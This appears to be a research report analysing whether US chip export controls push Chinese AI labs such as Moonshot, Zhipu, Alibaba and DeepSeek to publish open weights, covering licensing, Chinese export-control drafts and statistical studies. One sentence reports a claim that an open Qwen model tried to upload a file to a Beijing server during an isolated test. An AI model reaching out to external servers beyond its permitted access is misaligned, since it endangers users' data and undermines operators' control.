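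Moonshot changed its licence to collect some of this money. Under earlier Kimi licences, large services only had to display the model's name, according to the blog Interconnected. The blog expects the agreements required for K3 to include revenue sharing. In this example, the lab would need a 20% share of the hosts' sales to match its own. Willison (2026) noted that when Moonshot published the weights on July 27, the model marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers, most of them charging Moonshot's price for input. The matching prices would fit a revenue-sharing deal, though the hosts may just have copied Moonshot's price.

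A shortage of serving chips does not by itself explain why a developer would publish its weights. A developer can let another company run its model without making the weights public, as Anthropic does with Amazon, which runs Claude in its own data centres. A Chinese lab could in principle make a similar deal, so there must be further reasons for letting everyone download the model, and some of them have little to do with chips.

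### Improvements, trust and Chinese hardware

One possible reason is that outsiders will do research for free. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China cannot accumulate hardware as the United States does, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them. Every outside test or fine-tune uses someone else's compute. But few outsiders have enough compute for experiments at the scale of a frontier model, which are the ones a lab short of chips most needs help with. Competitors can use the improvements as well. The lab also can't see how people use its model when others host it.

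Many foreign customers do not want to send their data to a Chinese company, and with open weights they don't have to. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk that in the American market "people just don't accept your API". This reason to publish weights would exist without chip controls. Running a model locally does not end all suspicion, however. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

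Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming software for its chips, and are reluctant to switch. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei and its competitors can tune their own software to run it well without the developer's help. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the CUDA advantage, though he said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Cheung and Wang take these remarks from a text posted on GitHub, so they are less certain than a published interview. The benefit goes mainly to chipmakers and the Chinese government, and a lab could provide much of it by giving Huawei the weights privately.

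### How scarcity could keep a model closed

Scarce compute can also make a model more expensive to give away, because each training run uses chips that could have served paying customers. In the example above, a three-month run on 10,000 H100e costs the lab about $140 million in lost sales if the lab is turning customers away. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the run costs little more than electricity.

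The lab has already spent this money when it decides whether to publish, so in economic terms only future income should matter. But a lab with few chips also takes longer to replace a model. If it can train one strong model a year, publishing that model gives competitors its best work for a year, whereas a lab that trains four can publish an old one and sell the next. The lab also has to pay for its next run, and outside hosts with newer chips may serve its published model for less than it can.

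A lab short of inference chips can earn less from a closed model, so it has more reason to publish the weights. A shortage of training chips makes the model harder to replace, which is a reason to keep it closed. The 2023 chip rule probably hurt training more than inference, and the April 2025 ban on the H20, a chip well suited to inference, probably hurt inference more. If this reasoning is right, the H20 ban should have done more than the 2023 rule to encourage open releases.

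Recent licences suggest developers are trying to get some of both benefits. Alibaba published the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, but certain services built on it need a separate licence if their operator's revenue exceeds $50 million in 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such condition. This fits the idea that developers are more reluctant to give away models that cost more to train, though a company with plenty of chips would have the same incentive.

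Charging for a licence also carries the risk that Washington will block the deal. The US government's power to block transactions with Chinese firms may not cover a company that only downloads weights. But Interconnected points out that if the company has to sign a contract with Moonshot, that contract is a transaction the government can block.

### What developers say about their reasons

In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that open source was more cultural than commercial. He said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, that doing so earned respect and attracted talented people, and that a closed model gives only temporary protection from competitors. He also called the ban on advanced chips the company's main problem, but he discussed it separately.

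Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", which forced it to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency (quoted in Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Her remark is good evidence that the compute shortage affected Moonshot, but she was explaining how it trains models and did not mention publishing them.

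Li gives the most direct explanation of why a developer changed its policy. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. He said Zhipu's leaders learned from DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships.

Executives have reasons to tailor their statements to their audience. A founder recruiting researchers will stress openness as a value, and one talking to investors may stress the chip shortage to explain why the company trails American labs. Li's comment about Zhipu's API is more convincing because an executive gains little by admitting that customers reject the product.

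Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. According to Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and published later ones after the first attracted little interest. Moonshot and Zhipu both kept their models closed while under the US chip controls, so the controls alone did not make them publish. Weak demand and a competitor's success came just before the change to open weights. The chip shortage may still have mattered, since a lab with enough chips to win customers in other ways might have stayed closed.

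### What Beijing wants from open weights

The State Council, China's cabinet, made widespread use of AI the central aim of its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. Free models help with this, and officials also pay for adoption more directly. USCC reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, often for data centres that use Chinese chips. The government also subsidises users' access to models. USCC leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to having less compute. In 2025 four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by one estimate. Bank of America estimated total Chinese spending at up to $98 billion.

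Beijing also has security reasons to support open weights. Cheung and Wang write that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. No supplier can cut off their access, as even a Chinese one could with a closed model.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source. Many listeners took this as a firm endorsement of open weights, but Webster notes that Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster expects officials to stop open releases only if they see security risks that developers cannot reduce and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

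Chinese officials and scholars were already discussing limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core to national security | In principle not published, or only in a strictly limited way |

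On July 7 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models. RANE (2026) notes that the restrictions could have covered both open-weight and closed models.

The draft that followed on October 16 was much friendlier to open weights. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The thresholds for large models are in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine. The core technology of a model would be restricted if any of these applies:

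- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks in the world's top ten.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The proposed controls would have little effect on Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro because their weights are already published. This does not apply to Ernie 5.0, which is closed.

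The draft treats past and future releases differently, though people often describe it as an exemption for open source. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls. A developer that publishes new restricted technology would still be exporting it, and would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will grant more or less as soon as the developer applies. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, sets out both rules. The licence would place little burden on developers under the proposed terms, but it would give the ministry a procedure that it could tighten later without a new law.

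The ministry says its easier terms for some exports reflect "graded and classified" management, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), so Chen's idea of tiers has reached a draft rule, at least in part. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16, and public consultation closed on November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

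The draft also affects the alternatives to publication. A Chinese company could sell API access to foreigners without a licence, but this is little use to a lab without enough chips. Installing a restricted closed model on a foreign company's servers would count as a technology export and need a licence. A Chinese company could get an automatic licence to deploy such a model on its own cloud abroad, but the US remote-access rule now makes it harder to get American chips there. Publishing the weights would probably be the easiest legal way for a lab to let foreign companies run its best model. If the ministry adopts the draft unchanged, Chinese policy and American chip controls would both push such a lab towards publishing.

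### Alibaba's changes of direction

Alibaba has a large cloud business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on chips from its own semiconductor unit (TechNode, *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model*, 2026). If chip shortages lead developers to publish their weights, Alibaba should be more willing than a start-up to keep its best models closed. It did keep its largest models, the Max line, closed for most of their history.

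| Period | Max models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to spring 2026 | Earlier versions, up to Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Published, with licence conditions |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba published smaller models throughout this time and said smaller versions of Qwen4 would follow, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model Alibaba had opened, so Stan's description of Qwen4-Max as closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships" is misleading.

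Commercial motives explain the closed models at least as well as chips do. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Alibaba also began charging for its Qwen Code programming tool in the same period, and suggests that the company wanted revenue from its best models more than reach. Chinese media had already reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish all the weights and managers cared more about API income. Webster adds that a cloud provider can sell other services to customers who come for a closed model. Selling these services requires chips, so the commercial and chip explanations overlap.

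The release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights is harder to explain by chip scarcity. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued no new chip rule between the closed Qwen3.7-Max and the open Qwen3.8-Max, but the competition changed. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Moonshot and Zhipu traded the open-weight lead while Alibaba kept its Max models closed. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot unveiled K3. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* attributes the decision to open the model to Alibaba wanting influence over the software developers will use to build AI agents, after other Chinese firms had won customers with cheap open models.

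Chip access does not explain Alibaba's return to a closed model either. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on November 11, five days before the United States announced its rule on overseas rentals. If Alibaba expected to lose rented chips, the scarcity argument implies it should have been keener to let other companies run its model. The October draft may have influenced the decision, because Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and would need an automatic licence before publication, but there is no evidence that it did. Alibaba also cut its price to $4.50 per million output tokens, from about $6 for Qwen3.8-Max. In Xu and colleagues' game, a lower fee comes with less openness only when a developer moves from Harvest to Dominate, which means it now wants to keep customers it was willing to lose. The comparison is loose, because the game holds model quality fixed, while Alibaba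 says its new model finishes tasks with fewer tokens.

Not all other companies fit the scarcity account. ByteDance does, since it has a great deal of compute and keeps its Doubao models closed. But Baidu published Ernie 4.5 in 2025 and then kept Ernie 5.0 closed while the US controls were still in place. Meta published its Llama models for years with far more chips than any Chinese lab. A shortage of chips is therefore not necessary for openness, and the early closed models from Moonshot and Zhipu show that it is not sufficient.

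## Statistical tests of whether controls encouraged openness

Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu each changed their policy on publishing weights while the US controls were in force, and each change has several possible causes. Economists try to separate such causes by comparing many firms or software projects, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to open AI in China. Other economists have applied it to earlier American restrictions on Chinese firms, with conflicting results.

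### Difference-in-differences and event studies

A difference-in-differences test compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese labs published the weights of 40% of their models before a chip rule and 70% after it, while labs elsewhere went from 30% to 50%. The Chinese share rose by 30 points and the other labs' share by 20, so the test attributes the 10-point difference to the rule.

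This comparison works only if the Chinese share would also have risen by 20 points without the rule. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly. An event study checks something close to it by estimating the gap between the two groups for each week or month, relative to a baseline just before the policy. If the gap stays flat beforehand and widens only afterwards, the policy is a more likely cause. But anything else that affected one group at the same time would produce the same pattern.

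The AI boom makes it hard to isolate the effect of the controls. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers 30 large chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It uses what managers told investors to sort the companies into those that the controls affected and those they didn't. The affected companies spent 68% more on research and development (R&D) in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while the rest spent 27% more. The controls may not explain this 41-point gap, because the affected companies sold AI chips and the tools to make them, so they also gained most from the boom, as CSIS points out. The study is reasonable evidence that the controls did not deprive American chip companies of research money, but it provides little evidence about Chinese AI developers, the customers who were losing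 access.

### Forks of AI projects around four policy events

Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy events that had very different effects on chip access. A fork is a personal copy of a project's files that a programmer makes to use or change them.

| Event | Date | Chip access in the following five weeks |
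|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act | August 9, 2022 | The act itself changed nothing, but Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in late August |
| First general chip controls | October 7, 2022 | The chip provisions took force on October 21 |
| Expanded chip controls | October 17, 2023 | New A800 and H800 sales stopped within a week |
| Revised export rules | December 2, 2024 | Chinese companies could still buy the H20 |

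The dataset has one entry for each repository, event and week. Repositories on a list of generative-AI projects count as related to large language models (LLMs), and the rest form a comparison group. Each fork goes into a "China-associated" or a "US-associated" series. After the events, forks of LLM repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the China-associated series (about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories) and by 0.012 in the US-associated one.

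The difference of 0.131 could mean that Chinese programmers became busier on GitHub in general. To account for this, Jin and colleagues also calculate a triple difference, which takes the gap between the two countries' changes for LLM repositories and subtracts the same gap for other repositories. This strengthens the design, but the 0.131 they highlight is the figure before that subtraction. The short windows also help. ChatGPT appeared more than seven weeks after the October 2022 rule, so it cannot have inflated activity in the five weeks after the rule.

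They found the widest divergence around the events that directly restricted advanced chips, as one would expect if chip access mattered. Their list does not include the H20 ban of April 2025, which would have been a sharper test than the CHIPS Act because it affected sales immediately.

### Who counts as Chinese

The study infers a programmer's country from the hour at which they fork a repository. It counts forks made in hours 0 through 17, an 18-hour window, as China-associated and later forks as US-associated. The paper does not name the time zone, but it is most likely Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which GitHub uses for its public records.

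| Place (summer time) | Local hours counted as China | Local hours counted as the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. | 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. |
| Bengaluru | 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. | 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. |
| Berlin | 2 a.m. to 8 p.m. | 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. |
| New York | 8 p.m. to 2 p.m. | 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. |
| San Francisco | 5 p.m. to 11 a.m. | 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. |

The China-associated series includes the entire European and Indian working days. It also includes five hours of a nine-to-six working day in New York and three in San Francisco. The US-associated series includes almost no one in China except people working through the night.

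The longer window explains only part of the result. If forks had risen evenly around the clock, the 18-hour series would have gained three times as much as the six-hour one, but it gained about 12 times as much. The increase therefore came mainly outside the American afternoon, but these series can't distinguish a surge of interest in China from one in Europe or India. Counting only forks made between 01:00 and 05:00 UTC would better approximate Chinese activity, because that is morning in China and the middle of the night in Europe, though it would still include Japan, South Korea and much of Southeast Asia. The locations that many programmers list on their GitHub profiles could also help identify where forks came from.

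The choice of baseline causes a separate problem. Jin and colleagues measure every change against the week before the event. If they counted weeks back from the date of the rule, that week in 2022 largely coincided with China's National Day holiday (October 1 to 7). Forks would then have jumped when Chinese programmers returned to work, even without the rule. The comparison with other repositories removes this effect only if the holiday reduced forks by the same number in both groups.

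Other events also fall inside the windows. DeepSeek published V3 on December 26, 2024, in the fourth week after the December rule, and a popular Chinese model gives programmers everywhere a reason to copy LLM projects. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, which matters if the list of generative-AI projects includes image tools. Neither release was a response to the policy event before it, because models take longer than a few weeks to train.

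The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. Jin and colleagues cluster their standard errors by repository, which accounts for correlation within a repository from week to week, but not for a shock that hits thousands of repositories in the same week, as DeepSeek's release would have. The study has many repositories but only four events and two series, so it effectively has very few independent comparisons.

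### From forks to releases

Even a perfect measure of Chinese forking would describe demand for open models, not their supply. Forking a repository is free, takes seconds and needs no AI chips, and the copy usually contains code rather than weights. The projects include American ones, and Jin and colleagues report that Chinese programmers used American open models extensively. A Chinese engineer who forked the code for Meta's Llama after a chip rule would add to the 0.143 estimate, even if no Chinese company had published anything.

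The paper counts open-model releases by country, and Chinese releases rose rapidly after 2022. It compares that count with the policy dates but has no comparison group, so the rise could equally have other causes.

Its evidence on research has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for terms linked to saving compute, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits), and sorted the papers into six topics. For each topic, they subtracted the number of American contributions from the number of Chinese ones and measured how that difference had changed since the third quarter of 2022. China's lead grew after the first controls, which they interpret as a shift in China's research emphasis.

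Counts cannot show a shift in emphasis when a country's total output is growing. Suppose each country starts with 100 contributions on fast inference. If all Chinese AI research then triples and all American AI research doubles, the measure rises from 0 to 100, although inference has the same share of each country's work as before. Chinese AI publishing did grow sharply relative to American publishing in these years, as the paper documents. Each author also counts separately, so a paper with ten Chinese authors adds ten. Dividing each country's count by its total AI contributions would fix both problems fairly easily.

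Jin and colleagues are careful about the causal claim. They write that containment "is associated with" a more open ecosystem and call their results "consistent with" a response to the controls, though they also refer to a "broader consequence" of containment in their discussion section. The association suggests that interest in LLM projects rose more in Asian and European hours than in American ones around these dates, but it provides almost no evidence about developers' decisions to publish.

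### What earlier controls did to Chinese firms

A larger body of research examines whether American restrictions make Chinese firms innovate more. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an unusually good comparison group. In 2006 the US government drafted a rule to restrict 77 categories of products with military uses, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The study compares Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The government considered products' military value and whether other countries sold them, so it did not drop products at random, but the two groups of firms are far more alike than importers and non-importers would be.

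Most other studies use the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that need a licence for most American goods. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, matches listed Chinese firms to unlisted ones with similar patent records. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) studies research spending from 2015 to 2022, and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) follows listed firms' finances up to 2024.

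| Study | Restriction | Effect on the restricted firms |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | R&D spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | No significant change in R&D spending, fewer assets |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |

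Albertson and colleagues also cite several papers that find more innovation after an Entity Listing. Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers measure innovation. Many use R&D intensity, which is research spending divided by a firm's assets or sales. A firm that spends 10 million yuan on research and has 100 million in assets has an intensity of 10%. If its assets shrink by 36% and its research spending stays the same, the intensity rises to 15.6%. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the increases that earlier studies reported.

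The 2007 rule restricted particular products and left firms free to buy everything else, while an Entity Listing cuts a firm off from most American technology and discourages Americans from working with it. Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

Chip controls are closer to the 2007 rule, because they restrict a product for a whole country. This similarity is weaker support for the argument that shortages spur innovation than it might seem. The manufacturers in that study could still use their laboratories to design a replacement for a lost American component, but AI developers need compute to test ideas, so losing chips takes away much of their ability to do research.

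The evidence is more consistent about suppliers. Liu and colleagues found that domestic suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies, and Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents from firms in fields that supply the sanctioned ones. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) reaches a similar result with a different method, measuring how closely two countries' technologies are connected by how often their patents cite each other. After American sanctions, Chinese firms in the sanctioned sectors and firms that relied on those sectors performed worse, while firms further up the supply chain became more productive and produced better innovations. In a 2026 summary, Han and colleagues add that Chinese firms in sectors less connected to American technology filed more patents but earned lower profits.

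Applied to AI, these results support the idea that chip controls help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei more than the labs that buy the chips. They don't show what the labs will do with their models. Han and colleagues' data end in 2021, before the chip controls began. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research because labs such as DeepSeek mostly share their methods through papers and code, and patent counts don't show whether a developer is open or closed.

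*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) looks instead at published research, which is closer to what AI labs produce. It finds that scientists in China cited American work less after 2016 but published about as much as before, while ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive. Much of the change began before the main policies, and the study attributes it to perceived hostility rather than formal rules. This complicates any study that measures effects from the date of a chip rule, because Chinese programmers might turn to open models out of a general fear of losing American technology, even if the rule itself did not harm them.

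Controls can also fail, at least in part. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper, estimate that four rounds of American controls cut US chip exports to China by 21% over the period to August 2024. Meanwhile, exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producing countries rose by 66.2%. The trade categories mix AI chips with ordinary ones, so the 21% does not measure how much compute AI labs lost. But other countries did fill a gap in equipment, which is one way controls on American goods could have little effect on the total supply.

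### A better test with the November 2026 rule

The earlier chip rules applied to all Chinese developers at once, so Jin and colleagues had to compare China with the United States. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should affect some Chinese developers much more than others. A developer that rents most of its compute in Malaysia could lose a great deal, while one that uses chips in China would lose little. Comparing the two would avoid some of the differences between countries, because both are under the same government, follow the same rivals and read the same papers.

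A researcher could estimate:

Y = developer effect + month effect + β × (D × After)

Y is the outcome for one developer in one month, such as whether it published the weights of its strongest model. D is the share of the developer's compute that it rented abroad before the rule. After is 1 once the rule applies and 0 before. The developer effect removes lasting differences between developers, such as ByteDance's preference for closed models, and the month effect removes anything that affects all developers equally. β is the change in openness linked to moving from renting no compute abroad to renting all of it there.

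Suppose five developers rent 70% of their compute abroad and five rent 10%. After the rule, the more dependent group increases the share of its best models that it publishes from 50% to 70%, and the other group increases its share from 55% to 60%. The difference-in-differences is 15 points. Since the groups' dependence differs by 60 points, β is 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25 points. A positive β would support the claim that scarcity encourages openness, and a negative one would suggest that developers hold on to models they can no longer replace quickly.

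The same comparison can test whether the rule weakens the models. If the developers lost all their rented chips and replaced none of them, the dependent group would fall a further four to six months behind the frontier under the lag formula, and the other group less than a month. That gap should be visible even though different ways of measuring the lag disagree by about two months. Researchers should report both outcomes.

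The "after" period should begin in March 2027, once the February deadline for existing rentals has passed. A study should treat the months from November to February separately in case developers rush to finish training runs. D should be measured in early 2026 or before, since some companies may have moved their work in anticipation of the rule. An event study covering 2025 and 2026 would show whether the two groups were already diverging.

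Three other changes could distort the comparison:

- China's draft export controls would cover the largest models, whose developers may also be the ones that rent the most compute abroad. Analysing smaller models separately would reduce this problem.
- American labs' new defences against distillation took hold at around the same time, and affect some Chinese developers more than others.
- The November rule also hits the comparison group. Morrison Foerster notes that it makes it harder for foreign factories to show that chips from unapproved designers fall outside the controls. Developers that rely on Chinese-designed chips made abroad could therefore lose supplies too, though probably more slowly than a cancelled rental takes effect.

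A more basic limit is that China has perhaps ten developers that release models near the frontier, too few for the usual formulas for statistical significance. Albertson and colleagues deal with small groups of firms by using a permutation test, which would also work here. The researcher reassigns the "dependent" label in every possible way and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Ten developers can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.4%. Six developers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, which raises the minimum to 5%.

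Measuring D will be the hardest part. Chinese developers don't publish how much compute they rent, and journalists report the largest deals most often, which would make small developers look less dependent than they are. Sorting developers into high and low dependence is more realistic than estimating exact percentages. Recording whether each developer uses its foreign chips for training or for serving customers would also help, because the argument that scarcity encourages openness applies mainly to a shortage of serving chips. Researchers could publish their classification before the February deadline so that nobody could adjust it later to fit the results.

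## What happened to Chinese releases after each change

A statistical test of the November 2026 rule will have to wait until well into 2027, but individual models already offer some evidence. For each release, an analyst needs to know which chips the developer used, how anyone knows this, and what the developer would have published with different chips. Nobody can be certain about the last point. Arithmetic can narrow it down, though, because developers of open-weight models often publish the two numbers that largely determine the compute for the main training run:

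operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is about three times the factor for running a model, because training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
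| Zhipu's GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The estimates take their inputs from the developers' technical reports, including Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They leave out experiments and the reinforcement learning after the main training run, so they understate what each model cost to develop.

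### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on H800s

According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. The main run took 2.664 million of them, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million, which many news stories presented as the cost of building the model.

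The same report says this sum excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of owning the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, as well as H20s. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, but if it is right, the V3 run used about a fifth of the company's H800s.

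DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, it put the extra training at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure is sometimes quoted as the cost of R1, but it excludes V3's training, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also reported running early experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

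Outsiders know about the hardware only from DeepSeek's own description, which is plausible. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the chip-hours in the main run gives about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed and 17% of its peak 8-bit speed. A well-run cluster can reach that speed, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to train the published model.

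V3 and R1 show what a developer could do while the H800 was still legal to buy. If the 2023 rule had applied from the start, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the peak speed of its H800 cluster, and Nvidia did not sell the H20 until later. V3 would probably have been smaller or come out later.

Zhipu's paper *GLM-5* states that DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones, to suit the H800. Zhipu considered this number wrong for other hardware and cut it by a third in its own model.

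### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on H20s

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that software has made chip controls futile, and their main example is Hunyuan-Large. Tencent published the model's weights and training code in November 2024 with a note saying it had used H20s, which were legal to buy at the time.

The paper also examines whether the training code alone would have revealed the hardware:

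1. The scripts use NCCL, a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips.
2. They use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the generation that includes the A100, which rules out older chips.
3. They turn on a fast way of sharing memory between chips that Nvidia restricts to data-centre models.

This leaves the A100, the H100, the H20 and a few others, which the code can't tell apart, so the H20 claim depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had a reason to name a legal chip, but it had openly named A100s for an image model that May, so it does not seem to have been hiding its hardware.

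Gupta and colleagues treat Tencent's use of A100s and H100s in other projects as evidence of evasion. The A100s are weak evidence because Chinese companies could buy them freely before the autumn of 2022. The H100s are more suspicious, but the project that used them needed eight, which is a single server that Tencent could have rented abroad.

The paper says that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's. If both chips run at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, Tencent would have needed about 5,700 H20s or 850 H100s to finish Hunyuan-Large's main run in 90 days. At $12,000 per H20 and $30,000 per H100, the H20s would have cost $68 million, compared with $26 million for the H100s.

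Tencent could afford to make up for the H20's slower speed by buying more of them, and Nvidia shipped roughly a million in 2024. Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a rich company can do this, at least for a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. But it does not show that banning the H20 would have been futile, since Tencent relied on being able to buy it.

### Releases during the H20 ban

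Chinese releases continued after the United States banned the H20 in April 2025. Alibaba published Qwen3 in late April, MiniMax published M1 in June, and Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 on June 30. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 followed in July.

Much of the work on these models came before the H20 ban, and developers kept the chips they already had. MiniMax reported that M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $535,000 in rent. Nvidia had stopped selling the H800 to China 18 months before the H20 ban.

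The ban also removed little training compute. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next one. At $12,000 each, that is about 875,000 chips or 131,000 H100e, which is less than 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute at the end of 2025. Counting each H20 as one H100, which may be fairer for inference, raises the share to about a fifth. The ban should therefore have mainly made AI services slower or more expensive, which a list of model releases would not show.

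The timing also gives little support to the idea that the ban made developers more open. In February 2025, two months before the ban, Baidu announced that it would open Ernie 4.5 on June 30. Zhipu's Li Zixuan attributed his company's change of policy to R1's success in January.

### GLM-5 and the claim about Huawei chips

Zhipu released GLM-5 on February 11, 2026. The US government had put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, so Zhipu could not legally buy American chips without a licence. Many people took GLM-5 as proof that a Chinese developer could now train a leading model without Nvidia. An article on Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, cites Reuters for the claim that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Huawei Ascends, using Huawei's MindSpore software.

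On the day of the release, Reuters reported more narrowly, citing Zhipu's statement, that the company had used Chinese chips "for inference", including Ascends and products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Zhipu's technical report likewise describes how its engineers adapted the finished model to run on seven Chinese chip platforms.

The claim may originally have been about a different model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* describes GLM-Image, an image model that Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) reportedly trained on Ascend chips with MindSpore. Someone could easily have confused the two GLM models.

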